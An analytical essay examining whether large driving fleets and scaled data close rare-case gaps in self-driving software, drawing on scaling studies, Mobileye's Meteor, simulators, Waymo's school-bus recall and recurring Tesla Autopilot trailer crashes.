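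Under Karpathy's rule, going from three nines of reliability (99.9%) to four (99.99%) takes as much work as going from two to three. If work meant the amount of data, this would be far more optimistic than any of the scaling laws. With a scaling exponent of 0.4 and no floor on the error, each additional nine takes 316 times as much data as the one before. If Tesla's useful data doubled every year, the company would gain a nine about every eight years, but Karpathy's guess implies one about every two years. His estimate is very rough, but better networks, labels and training methods would have to account for much of the difference. He was describing the work of a whole engineering team, which can change the network whenever improvement slows.

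Steady progress could still take a long time. Matching the human rate of fatal crashes would take about eight nines, if the nines measure the share of miles driven without a fatal crash (99.999999%). At two or three nines every five years, software starting from none would need 13 to 20 years. This is only an illustration, because Karpathy didn't say what his nines counted. He also said that Tesla's strategy was more scalable than Waymo's and that he expected self-driving to end up looking more like it. So he thought large fleets were the right approach, but he still described self-driving as "nowhere near done".

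### Why a good average can hide a blind spot

Scaling laws usually describe average loss, and a network can reduce its average loss almost indefinitely without learning to handle one rare hazard. For example, if a fallen motorcyclist lying in the lane appears in one training example in 100 million, the network could estimate the chance that a person is there at one in a million, and this error would barely raise its average loss.

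A common form of loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. For the fallen motorcyclist, q is about one in a million, so the loss is about 13.8. If q were 50%, the loss would be 0.69, so being almost certain and wrong gives a loss only 20 times as large as not knowing. In an average over 100 million examples, the motorcyclist adds 0.00000014 to the loss.

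If the average loss is 0.5, a 0.1% improvement on ordinary scenes reduces it by 0.0005, about 3,600 times as much as detecting the motorcyclist would. Learning to detect the motorcyclist would even raise the average loss if it made ordinary scenes worse by one part in a million, so training would tend to leave the error in place. Ten thousand different blind spots, each this rare and severe, would together account for only about 0.3% of the average loss, so a graph of loss against data could look excellent even if all of them remained.

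As training data grows, the network's errors on fallen motorcyclists may fall along with its other errors if they come from a general weakness, such as poor detection of small objects. This is less likely if they come from a pattern the network has learned well. In almost every recording, people are upright and riders are on their motorcycles. More ordinary driving adds examples of this pattern, which may make the network more confident that a rider lying on the road is not a person.

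The labels can make the problem worse. In the large first stage of training, Li and colleagues taught the STELLAR networks only about objects that the auto-labelling program had reported with a confidence of at least 0.3. If such a program missed the motorcyclist, the error would add nothing to the loss. Tests on random driving probably wouldn't reveal it either, since a test set of a million examples has only a 1% chance of containing a fallen motorcyclist.

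Average loss gives little weight even to situations as common as lane changes. In the data that Naumann and colleagues used, lane changes made up only 3% and lane keeping 91.8%. With the largest dataset, the network's position error after three seconds was 1.54 metres for lane changes and 0.88 metres for lane keeping. The average for all driving was 0.91 metres, close to the figure for lane keeping.

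Engineers can instead train a network to reduce its worst-case loss, meaning the highest average loss in any group of situations. If fallen motorcyclists are the group with the highest loss, training concentrates on reducing that loss until another group's is higher. Giving their recordings extra weight in the ordinary average has a similar effect. Both methods require engineers to know that the group exists and to label it correctly. If labels are wrong, the group with the highest loss may be the one with the most labeling errors. Both methods also need enough different examples. With only three recordings of fallen motorcyclists, a large network can memorize them and reduce the group's training loss to almost zero, but still fail to recognize a fallen motorcyclist in a new recording.

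## Searching for and simulating the cases a model gets wrong

Engineers can look for the network's mistakes and collect more scenes like those, as Tesla does with its triggers, instead of relying on extra miles. So slow progress from ordinary driving does not by itself disprove the company's claim. A lot depends on how much a network improves with a few thousand well-chosen recordings, and on whether engineers can find or generate that many.

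### More rare scenes in the same amount of data

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how planning improves with more training data. They trained an end-to-end network to plan a path six seconds ahead, using up to 4 million short recordings that they had sorted into 23 types of situation. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's fell as a power law of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188, so halving it would take about 40 times the data. In closed-loop simulation, safety improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings.

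The team then chose two manoeuvres that the network planned badly. They added recordings of these manoeuvres to a training set of 2 million recordings, removing others to keep the total the same.

| Manoeuvre | Recordings of it in the training set | Average path error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing lanes near a side road | 4,972, then 7,218, then 21,836 | 0.788, then 0.711, then 0.529 |
| Joining a highway from a side road | 643, then 1,485, then 2,569 | 0.786, then 0.653, then 0.593 |

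Using about four times as many recordings reduced the error by 33% for the lane change and 25% for joining the highway. The paper lists 22.8% for the second, which does not match its own error values. The team added fewer than 17,000 recordings, whereas the same lane-change gain would have taken another 14.7 million random ones if the lane-change error had followed the overall curve.

That comparison understates the work targeting takes, because someone still has to find the 17,000 recordings. If the original set reflects how often the lane change occurs, finding them means searching about 6.8 million recordings. For joining the highway, the search would cover about 6 million, close to the 7 million that random collection would need. So targeting saves a great deal of storage, labelling and training but much less driving. This favours Tesla, because its customers already do the driving.

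The experiment is weaker evidence than its usual summary suggests. Jeon and colleagues cite it as showing that adding rare scenarios works better than sampling at random, but Zheng's team compared the result with the overall curve instead of training a network with the same number of extra random recordings for this test. The results table also omits the other 21 types, so we can't tell whether performance on any of them got worse, though the team replaced less than 1% of the training set. The test was also open-loop, meaning the network's outputs did not control the car.

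In another test, the team removed two types of situation from training, one of which was steering round an obstacle on a highway. After training on 50,000 recordings of other types, the network planned manoeuvres for the two missing types worse than for similar types it had trained on. With 2 million recordings, the gap was much smaller, and the network handled highway obstacles better than some types it had trained on. It had apparently combined fast driving with steering round obstacles at low speed. This is good evidence that a fleet doesn't have to record every type of situation, at least when the network has already trained on its components.

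Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for perception, which would train one network on extra rare scenes and another on the same number of extra random ones. Naumann and colleagues also recommend targeted collection, because the benefit of extra data differed between lane keeping, lane changes and turns. Their study was about planning too.

Engineers also have to decide which scenes count as rare and worth collecting. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) selects them using the network's current mistakes. At each pass through the training data, a program compares the predicted path of every road user with the real one and marks the scene if any error exceeds a threshold. A scene can lose its mark once the network has learned it. This works well for prediction, where the recorded path is the right answer, but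 less well for perception, where the right answer depends on labelling software.

### Mobileye's Meteor

Mobileye is trying to automate the step that Karpathy thought a person had to do, which is to work out what a group of failures has in common. Its tool, Meteor, is an AI agent that uses a model trained on both images and text. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give its training objective as

minimise over θ: max over s of the average loss on G(s)

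Here θ stands for the network's connection strengths, s is a scenario someone could describe in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is a supply of varied examples of that scenario. This is the worst-case loss from the previous section, except that Meteor, not an engineer, looks for the group with the highest loss.

The average in the formula protects against bad labels. Boosting, an older method, concentrates on the individual examples that a model gets most wrong, and these are often mislabelled. Suppose 200 clips of fallen riders have an average loss of 2, while 200 clips of ordinary cyclists have a loss of 0.3 each, except for one mislabelled clip with a loss of 14. A method that selects the single worst clip would train on the mislabelled cyclist. Meteor's objective would select the fallen riders, because the cyclists' average loss is only about 0.37.

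Meteor is an agent that searches an index of millions of hours of driving. Each clip has a description of about 120 words and scores for attributes such as visibility and rarity, all generated by a model. Meteor starts with a failure in the training set and proposes a cause. In Mobileye's example, the network seems to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognize a person. Meteor turns this into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", retrieves matching clips and runs the network on them. If the loss is much higher than average, Meteor accepts the failure as reproducible and sends the clips to training.

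When the index holds too few examples, a second tool called Genario generates them. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes how Genario recreates an obstacle in different shapes, sizes and positions, then changes the light and weather.

Under Mobileye's formula for learning from ambiguous data, increasing a rare case's share of the training data could greatly reduce the number of encounters needed to learn it. With the values used earlier, a case that makes up one in ten million training examples needs about 10,000 encounters. If engineers raise its share to one in a thousand, one encounter is enough under the formula, though a real network would also need varied examples.

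Neither Mobileye publication reports error rates before and after training on Meteor's clips, so there is no public measurement of how well Meteor works. It starts from failures in the training set, and it can detect a failure only if the label is right. A high loss on the retrieved clips confirms that the network performs poorly on them, but not that the proposed cause is correct, since people with hidden legs may also tend to be small or far away in the image. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, which may exclude failures that recur but have no obvious name, such as those that depend on an unusual mixture of texture and glare.

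Mobileye deliberately leaves out "black swans", combinations so unusual that it considers training against them unrealistic. If the tail is as heavy as in Koopman's second example, those combinations could make up much of the remaining risk. In its essay, Mobileye still counts searching a large fleet for rare events among the methods that help, and more than 8 million vehicles upload data to the company every day.

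### Scenes that no car recorded

A simulator can generate a scene with a trailer across the road at dusk as often as engineers want. The scene is already labeled, because the engineers specified where the trailer is. Unlike a recording, a simulator can also show what happens when the software brakes too late.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a simulator that starts from a compact summary of a scene's road layout, objects and traffic lights. Generative models turn this summary into synthetic camera images and lidar measurements. Engineers can set the weather and time of day with a text prompt, so they can test one real junction under many conditions. Large versions of these models produce the most detailed scenes, and smaller ones trained to imitate them run most of the tests. Waymo also uses the simulator to train its driving software by trial and error, rewarding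 good driving and penalising bad driving.

Waymo also uses the simulator to test fixes. When the Critic flags bad driving on the road, Waymo generates a better response to train on, and the Critic must confirm the improvement in simulation before release. Waymo reported in August 2026 that the Critic examines tens of billions of simulated miles in addition to the real ones.

Elluswamy explained in his 2025 talk that Tesla's simulator is a network that takes past video and the car's next action, then generates the video that should follow for all eight cameras at once. It uses no separate description of the scene. Tesla connects it to the driving network, which receives the generated video and supplies the next action. The training data is easy to collect because every recorded trip pairs actions with their consequences, and bad driving is as useful as good driving for training the simulator.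 Engineers can also alter a recorded scene. In one demonstration, they made a vehicle that had stayed in its lane cut across the Tesla's path, while the rest of the traffic moved as before.

To show that the simulator was realistic, Elluswamy pointed to wheel rims and traffic lights that stayed consistent between cameras for a minute or more. Waymo calls its simulations "hyper-realistic and physically correct". Looking realistic to people is weak evidence, because a network may respond to details that people don't notice. Engineers could test a simulator better by running the same software on a real trip and on its simulated copy, then comparing which objects it detected and when it braked. They could also check whether a version that fails half as often in simulation fails half as often on the road. Neither company's account includes such results.

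Simulated road users also need to behave realistically. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that common research simulators can be biased so that everyone else always yields. Software that accelerates when it should give way then avoids a collision and scores well. Software that learns by trial and error in such a simulator may learn to do the same.

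A generator trained on fleet video can have the same gaps as the fleet, because each frame it produces is typical of similar moments in its training data. If few recordings show a white trailer fading into a bright sky, the generated trailer will probably look like the many trailers that stood out clearly, and the driving network will detect it. Engineers will then learn nothing new about the failure from thousands of generated images. The same problem affects unusual actions. Nearly all drivers brake for a trailer, so the training data contains very few examples of what happens when a car doesn't.

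A simulator could easily render all 15,625 configurations of the trailer in the earlier example, but its images are reliable mainly where the attributes combine in a simple way. Those are also the configurations to which a network can best generalise without help. Where three attributes interact, as when low sun, a pale trailer and a dirty lens wash out an edge, the simulator needs real examples or an accurate physical model of light and cameras. Waymo's explicit scene description at least specifies the geometry, though learned models still produce the sensor data.

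Errors can also go unnoticed because Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model. Sharing a model spreads improvements quickly, but if the model represents something badly, the simulator could render it wrongly, the driving software could mishandle it and the Critic could fail to flag the mistake. Waymo's main protection is that it also monitors real driving, where the sensor data do not come from the model.

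### Scoring a path through a rare situation

Even with a collection of rare scenes, engineers need a better way to score a model than measuring how far its path is from the human driver's. Waymo released a public dataset, *WOD-E2E* (2025), partly to meet this need. It contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours of driving, chosen from situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. According to *HERMES* (2026), which adds its own labels to the data, 2,037 segments are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

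The dataset's segments average about 11 seconds, so if 0.03% is a share of driving time, one of these situations would come up about every ten hours, or every 300 miles at 30 miles an hour. That is an upper limit on their frequency, and some of the scenes may be far rarer. But the dataset mostly tests how software copes with moderately unusual driving, and good results on it are weak evidence of how the software would handle a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles.

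For the Rater Feedback Score, people rate several possible paths through a scene. The software gets a high score if its own path is close to one they rated highly. This allows for more than one good path, but the rated paths can't cover everything that software might do.

Sun and colleagues tested how well the score reflects danger. They selected 151 scenes from the validation set and checked whether the software's path added any threat compared with the expert driver's. They used 32 types of threat based on California's driver handbook. Two leading planning networks, Poutine and RAP, added at least one threat in 65% and 51% of scenes, respectively. Poutine added threats in more scenes even though it stayed closer to the expert's path on average. Among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% added a threat.

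These percentages overstate the danger. The team told its annotators to mark every plausible threat, and many of the threats they marked were about poor driving quality. Only 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's had a collision threat. The most consistent annotators were researchers on the project, and they agreed with one another about 79% of the time. Even so, a 9% rate of collision threats is very high for software that will drive by itself.

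The scenes in which two different networks added threats overlapped by 73%, compared with about 40% expected by chance given their threat rates. If the same scenes are hard for quite different networks, a company that replaces its software can still use the hard scenes it collected for the old version.

### Waymo and the school buses

Violations in Austin, Texas, show what targeted fixing can achieve on public roads. Drivers there must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In the 2025–2026 school year, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The problem should have been relatively easy to fix, because stopped school buses are common and the school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, so others found and documented the failures for Waymo.

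According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car would stop or slow for a school bus, then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The rule against blocking such vehicles predated the release but had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo's testing did not prevent the release. On-road monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, shortly after most of the fleet had received the software.

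NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which formally recorded the November fix and added no new software. The cars that committed violations "after the recall" had therefore already had the fix for weeks.

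The district had told Waymo on 20 November that five violations had occurred since the company's 5 November letter announcing the update (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school travel times, and Waymo refused. In early December, the two sides spent four hours in a car park with seven buses and two Waymo cars. Waymo said it collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and that its performance had improved materially since the software update (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the test, and a school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Waymos "were not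 learning."

The best-documented later case appears to have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

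By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. Another came on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

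The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA opened its inquiry nearly a year after the fix. If there had been 10 incidents before the fix and 15 after, the monthly rate would have fallen from about 5 to 1.3, even though most incidents came after it. Neither the actual total nor the number of stopped buses that the cars met is public. Human drivers pass Austin's buses illegally about 7,000 times a year, but comparing them with Waymo's cars also requires the number of encounters. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That would be a clear improvement, although a violation doesn't always lead to a citation, and the first known one did not.

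The August fault that led to Waymo's recall was a decision error. The cars had detected the bus and were already responding to it, so more pictures of school buses would not have helped. In January, the software apparently could not reliably determine whether the bus's signals were on, which is a perception problem, and a remote worker then gave the wrong answer. The data from the car park could help software recognize the lights, but it could not correct the August fault or the remote worker's mistake.

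A tool like Meteor could identify "passing a stopped school bus" as a failure and retrieve hundreds of examples. But those failures would have different causes, and fixing one cause would not fix the others. To choose the right fix, engineers have to determine what the software detected in each incident, what it predicted and why it moved the car.

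## Crash types that recurred across versions of Autopilot

A distinctive type of crash that repeats is a good test of Tesla's claim, because the company already knows about the hazard. After May 2016, Tesla's engineers knew that a car on Autopilot had driven under a trailer crossing the road. If data from a large fleet helps software handle rare situations, this type of crash should have been among the first to disappear.

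The claim that data from millions of cars closes the gaps could mean that later software reliably handles a hazard once Tesla knows about it. If so, even one more crash of the same kind is strong evidence against the claim. It could also mean only that such crashes become rarer per mile, and checking that requires knowing how many there were and how far the cars drove.

### Trailers crossing the road

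On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's 2015 Model S was on Autopilot at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across his side of a divided highway. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof, and Brown died. His car had first-generation Autopilot hardware, with one forward camera, a radar and Mobileye's vision chip. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's log contained no sign that the software had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car gave no warning and did not brake.

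A person could easily have seen the trailer. A witness said sun glare was not a problem, and the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 91 metres to stop, so the software would have had to recognize the trailer roughly three seconds before impact.

NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the car didn't brake for the trailer. It braked automatically only if the camera and the radar agreed. Mobileye's chip classified objects using a large collection of images of the backs of vehicles, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. A trailer crossing at right angles has no speed along the road, so the radar measures the same closing speed as it would for a bridge or a sign.

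More data should fix the camera's part of this failure, since engineers can collect and label pictures of trailers seen from the side. But the crash supplied no such pictures. The images investigators recovered from the car's memory card showed an earlier, unrelated event, so Tesla would have had to find examples in other cars' recordings.

Jeremy Banner died on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, in a crash that "closely resembles the Williston crash", according to the NTSB's list of cases, *Partial Automation Investigations*. He was driving a 2018 Model 3, which had eight cameras, a radar and Tesla's own neural network in place of Mobileye's chip. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020) reports that he set the car's speed to 69 mph at 12.3 seconds before the crash and turned on Autopilot about two seconds later. He apparently did not steer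 in the last eight seconds, according to *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019). Neither Banner nor the car slowed down, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Driver in Fatal March Crash Was Using Autopilot, NTSB Says*. WUWF's *Court shields Tesla from punitive damages* (2025) reports that the truck driver had allegedly run a stop sign.

Banner's family sued, and several Tesla engineers testified that the company had made no changes to account for crossing traffic in the nearly three years between the two crashes (South China Morning Post, *Tesla did not fix Autopilot after fatal crash, engineers say*). One of them, Chris Payne, said that Tesla knew there could be cross traffic but that Autopilot "was not designed to detect that" (The Star, *Tesla failed to fix Autopilot after fatal crash, engineers say*, 2023). Tesla says that it has been open about this limitation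 and that drivers must always be ready to take over.

The engineers' account seems to conflict with Musk's 2016 statement that the coming radar update would "very likely" have saved Brown. Both could be true, because Tesla meant the update to make cars brake for any large object, and an engineer might not count that as a change to handle crossing traffic. If so, either Tesla did not carry the ability over to the new hardware, or it did not work on the trailer in front of Banner.

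The third fatal crash happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A 2023 Model Y on Autopilot was travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic when it hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it. Tesla had stopped fitting radar to North American Model Ys two years earlier, so this car relied on its cameras.

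| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 | Warrenton, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 | 2023 Model Y |
| Main sensors | One forward camera and radar | Eight cameras and radar | Cameras, no radar |
| Vision software | Mobileye's | Tesla's own network | A later Tesla network |
| Speed | 74 mph | Set to 69 mph | Highway speed |
| Software's response to the trailer | No detection in the log | No braking; Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing traffic | NHTSA has not published what the car detected |

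The blank in the last column matters because it leaves unclear why the Warrenton car crashed. If the car never detected the trailer, its perception failed in much the same way as in Brown's car, despite seven more years of data. If it detected the trailer but did not act, the fault lay elsewhere, and more pictures of trailers would not have helped.

### Fire trucks and motorcycles

Crashes at emergency scenes also recurred, and they prompted the defect investigation that NHTSA opened in 2021. In one, on 22 January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into the back of a fire truck that had stopped partly in the car's lane in Culver City, California. Fire trucks are common, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain these crashes. Stopped fire trucks, like crossing trailers, are hard to distinguish on radar from harmless objects beside or above the road.

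Motorcyclists have also died when Teslas hit them from behind. Police reported one crash in July 2022 in Draper, Utah, where the driver said he had Autopilot on, and another in April 2024 near Seattle, where the car was running FSD (Supervised). A motorcycle is narrow and often has a single tail light, so in a camera image at night it may resemble a car much further away. This perception problem differs from the one with the trailer, although in both kinds of crash the driver also failed to react.

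### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA's investigation is the largest public review of Autopilot crashes. The agency examined 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. Analysts studied video, data logs and crash recorders in depth for the 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of the crashes, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver's fault. The 489 include 75 crashes with the test version of FSD, so the results describe Autopilot and not Tesla's more advanced software. (NHTSA later investigated FSD crashes in glare and fog separately.) That left 467 crashes in three groups:

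- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road and left it.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, often without noticing, and the car drifted off the road.

All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were in the frontal group. They killed 14 people.

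NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible in 109 crashes, all in the frontal group. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight. A car at 65 mph covers 145 metres in five seconds and needs about 70 metres to stop, so at that speed the software in more than half of these crashes could have waited until the hazard was half as far away and still stopped in time. A hazard that a person can see at 145 metres may be only a few dozen pixels in a camera image, but the software had further chances to detect it at 100 and 80 metres.

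In 2017, by contrast, NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it reviewed left the driver and the software less than three seconds to react. The two samples are not comparable, because the earlier one covered all kinds of Autopilot crashes that set off an airbag. Still, hazards that appeared too suddenly for anyone to react can't explain the later crashes.

NHTSA observed the pattern "across all Tesla models and hardware versions", but it did not publish crashes per mile for each version, so the finding does not show whether newer versions were better. The agency could have found the same pattern in every version even if the newest cars had crashed a tenth as often as the oldest.

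### The defect and the recall

NHTSA found a defect in how Autopilot kept drivers engaged, but made no finding that its perception was defective. The agency assumed that driver assistance will sometimes meet things it can't handle. It objected that Tesla combined a capable system, which was easy to switch on and discouraged drivers from steering, with weak checks on whether they were watching the road. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" in this respect.

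In 2017 the agency had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It closed its investigation of the Williston crash without finding a defect and judged that Tesla had adequately dealt with foreseeable misuse. By then, Tesla had revised the timing of its hands-off-wheel warnings and had begun locking drivers who ignored them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about 2.03 million cars, covering every model it had built for the US market with any version of Autopilot. The remedy was a software update with more prominent controls and stronger warnings. Nearly 99% of the cars had received it by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

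NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day to review whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When testers covered the cabin camera, they identified no difference between when the warnings began before the update and after it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

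The number of crashes after the recall may be encouraging. In the last year of its review, NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall would be a large drop. But the agency had probably not yet received or analysed reports of every crash in that period, and some cars got the update late. No outcome of the query appears to be public as of December 2026.

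Since the recall changed warnings and controls, it can't tell us whether Tesla's software got better at detecting trailers.

### Many more miles

Three trailer crashes in seven years don't necessarily show a lack of progress, because Autopilot mileage grew enormously over that time. In June 2016, Tesla described Brown's death as the first known in just over 130 million miles with Autopilot on. By May 2019, the total was more than one billion miles, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB*.

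At one death per 130 million miles, three billion miles would result in about 23 deaths (3,000 ÷ 130). Autopilot had almost certainly passed three billion miles by August 2023, when NHTSA's review ended with 13 fatal crashes in its relevant groups. The death rate appeared to have fallen by at least 40%.

The two counts cover different kinds of crashes, however. NHTSA's groups leave out crashes in which another driver was at fault, while Tesla's figure is based on a crash in which the truck driver had failed to yield. The review contained four fatal crashes in which another driver was at fault and four more that NHTSA could not classify. Including all eight would bring the total to 21. Others may be missing because of gaps in the data that cars send to Tesla.

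The starting rate is an even bigger problem. Tesla calculated it when the first death occurred, so the death itself determined where the measurement stopped. Suppose deaths happen at random, on average once every m miles. The chance that the first one comes within x miles is then

1 − exp(−x/m)

The first death has a 63% chance of coming before m miles, in which case the software looks more dangerous than it is. It has a 39% chance of coming before m/2 miles, in which case the calculated rate is at least twice the true rate. In a few fleets the first death would come almost at once, and the calculated rate would be far too high. The day before Brown's death, the same method would have given a rate of zero.

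When someone counts miles until the nth event, statisticians can remove this bias by dividing n − 1, instead of n, by the miles. With one death, the corrected rate is zero, which isn't a useful estimate but shows how little a single event can tell us. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one death in 35 million miles to one in 5.1 billion. Over three billion miles, those rates would produce an average of 0.6 to 85 deaths.

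Ignoring this uncertainty can make a false trend look convincing. Brown died after about 130 million Autopilot miles and Banner after about a billion. If the true rate were one trailer death per 130 million miles, about 6.7 more would be expected over the 870 million miles between the two crashes. The chance of one or none would be about 1%, which looks like strong evidence that Tesla had improved the software.

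But we don't know the true rate. If it was constant, whatever it was, the first crash was equally likely to fall anywhere in the billion miles before the second, so the chance that it fell within the first 130 million is 13%. The long gap before Banner's death is therefore only slight evidence of improvement.

The Warrenton crash adds only limited evidence about whether the rate of these crashes fell. Suppose Autopilot had reached five billion miles by July 2023 and there had been no other deaths of this kind. If the rate were constant, the chance that the first two of the three crashes both fell within the first billion miles would be (1/5)², or 4%, which is low enough to suggest that the rate had fallen. But if the list is missing one crash between 2019 and 2023, the chance rises to about 10%, and if it is missing two, to 18%. NHTSA named Warrenton as an example and has not said how many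 of its 211 frontal crashes involved crossing trailers, so one or two missing cases are quite possible. If the true mileage was well above five billion, the evidence for a falling rate would be stronger.

Even a complete list of crashes wouldn't show how often the cars encountered crossing trucks. Trucks can't cross a highway that vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps. If drivers used Autopilot more on such highways, deaths per mile would fall even if the software didn't change. The right measure is the share of encountered trailers that the software missed, which only Tesla could estimate.

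NHTSA published one early comparison, which found that Teslas' rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after the company installed automatic steering. The comparison included all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation. It also compared driving with and without the feature installed, so it did not measure whether the feature improved as the fleet collected more data.

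The rate of trailer crashes may well have fallen, but a hazard Tesla had known about since 2016 could still kill someone in 2023, in a new car with new sensors and new software. This is strong evidence against the idea that a company will solve any problem its fleet encounters.

### Why the trailers may have kept coming

Failure to learn from data is only one possible reason for the later crashes. For Delray Beach, the best-supported explanation is that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to handle crossing traffic, as its engineers said under oath. Tesla was not unusual in this. When NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers after the Williston crash, none said that its automatic emergency braking, up to the 2016 models, was designed to brake for crossing vehicles. In NHTSA's track tests, a Mercedes did no better than a Tesla.

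If Tesla never tried to train the network for this task, the crash is little evidence of how well a network could have learned it. But the claim about fleet learning also depends on what the company does with its data. Someone has to decide that a problem is worth working on, and apparently nobody at Tesla decided that about crossing trailers in the almost three years after a famous fatal crash, even as the fleet grew.

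Tesla could also have reduced the risk without improving perception. It told drivers in the owner's manual to use automatic steering only on highways with controlled access. Yet the car's map classified the highway near Williston, where trucks could cross, as a "preferred" road, on which the software allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. The software already used the map to limit speed on some roads, so Tesla could also have used the map to keep the software from engaging on roads with cross traffic. Banner's widow argued that, after Brown's death, Tesla should have made Autopilot shut off in dangerous circumstances.

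The design explanation is weaker for Warrenton because by 2023 Tesla was letting customers test FSD, which has to handle crossing traffic at every junction. NHTSA counted Warrenton as an Autopilot crash, and it isn't clear how much perception software Autopilot and FSD shared at the time. If they shared little, improvements from years of fleet data may not have reached Autopilot. If they shared a lot, the crash is more troubling because it happened despite those improvements.

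Another explanation is that the software detected something, but with too little confidence to brake. Cars pass bridges and signs far more often than they meet crossing trailers. Suppose a car passes one harmless object per mile and meets a dangerous trailer once in 100 million miles. If the software mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for an obstacle, it will brake unnecessarily 10,000 times for each dangerous trailer it meets. Engineers can prevent most of these false alarms by requiring more confidence before the software brakes, but it will then miss more trailers.

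Tesla's 2016 radar plan set a 99.99% threshold for full braking, which shows how cautious engineers can be about braking unnecessarily. If the only choice were between full braking and none, that threshold would make sense only if stopping for nothing were about 10,000 times as bad as failing to stop for a real obstacle. The plan was less extreme than that because gentler braking would begin earlier, but the threshold suggests how much evidence the software might need before braking fully for a trailer.

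False braking is also the best public example of Tesla fixing a problem. After Tesla dropped radar in mid-2021, many owners of new Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that their cars slowed suddenly on clear highways, often where there were shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 cars with such reports and says that some of the data was consistent with the switch to cameras alone. Tesla released two targeted updates in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, and NHTSA closed the case without finding any collisions.

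Publicity probably inflated the earlier complaints, but it can't easily explain a decline this large on its own. The problem suited Tesla's method very well because it happened often, drivers noticed it immediately, and they usually pressed the accelerator, from which the company could see that the car had been wrong. None of this is true when the car fails to detect a trailer.

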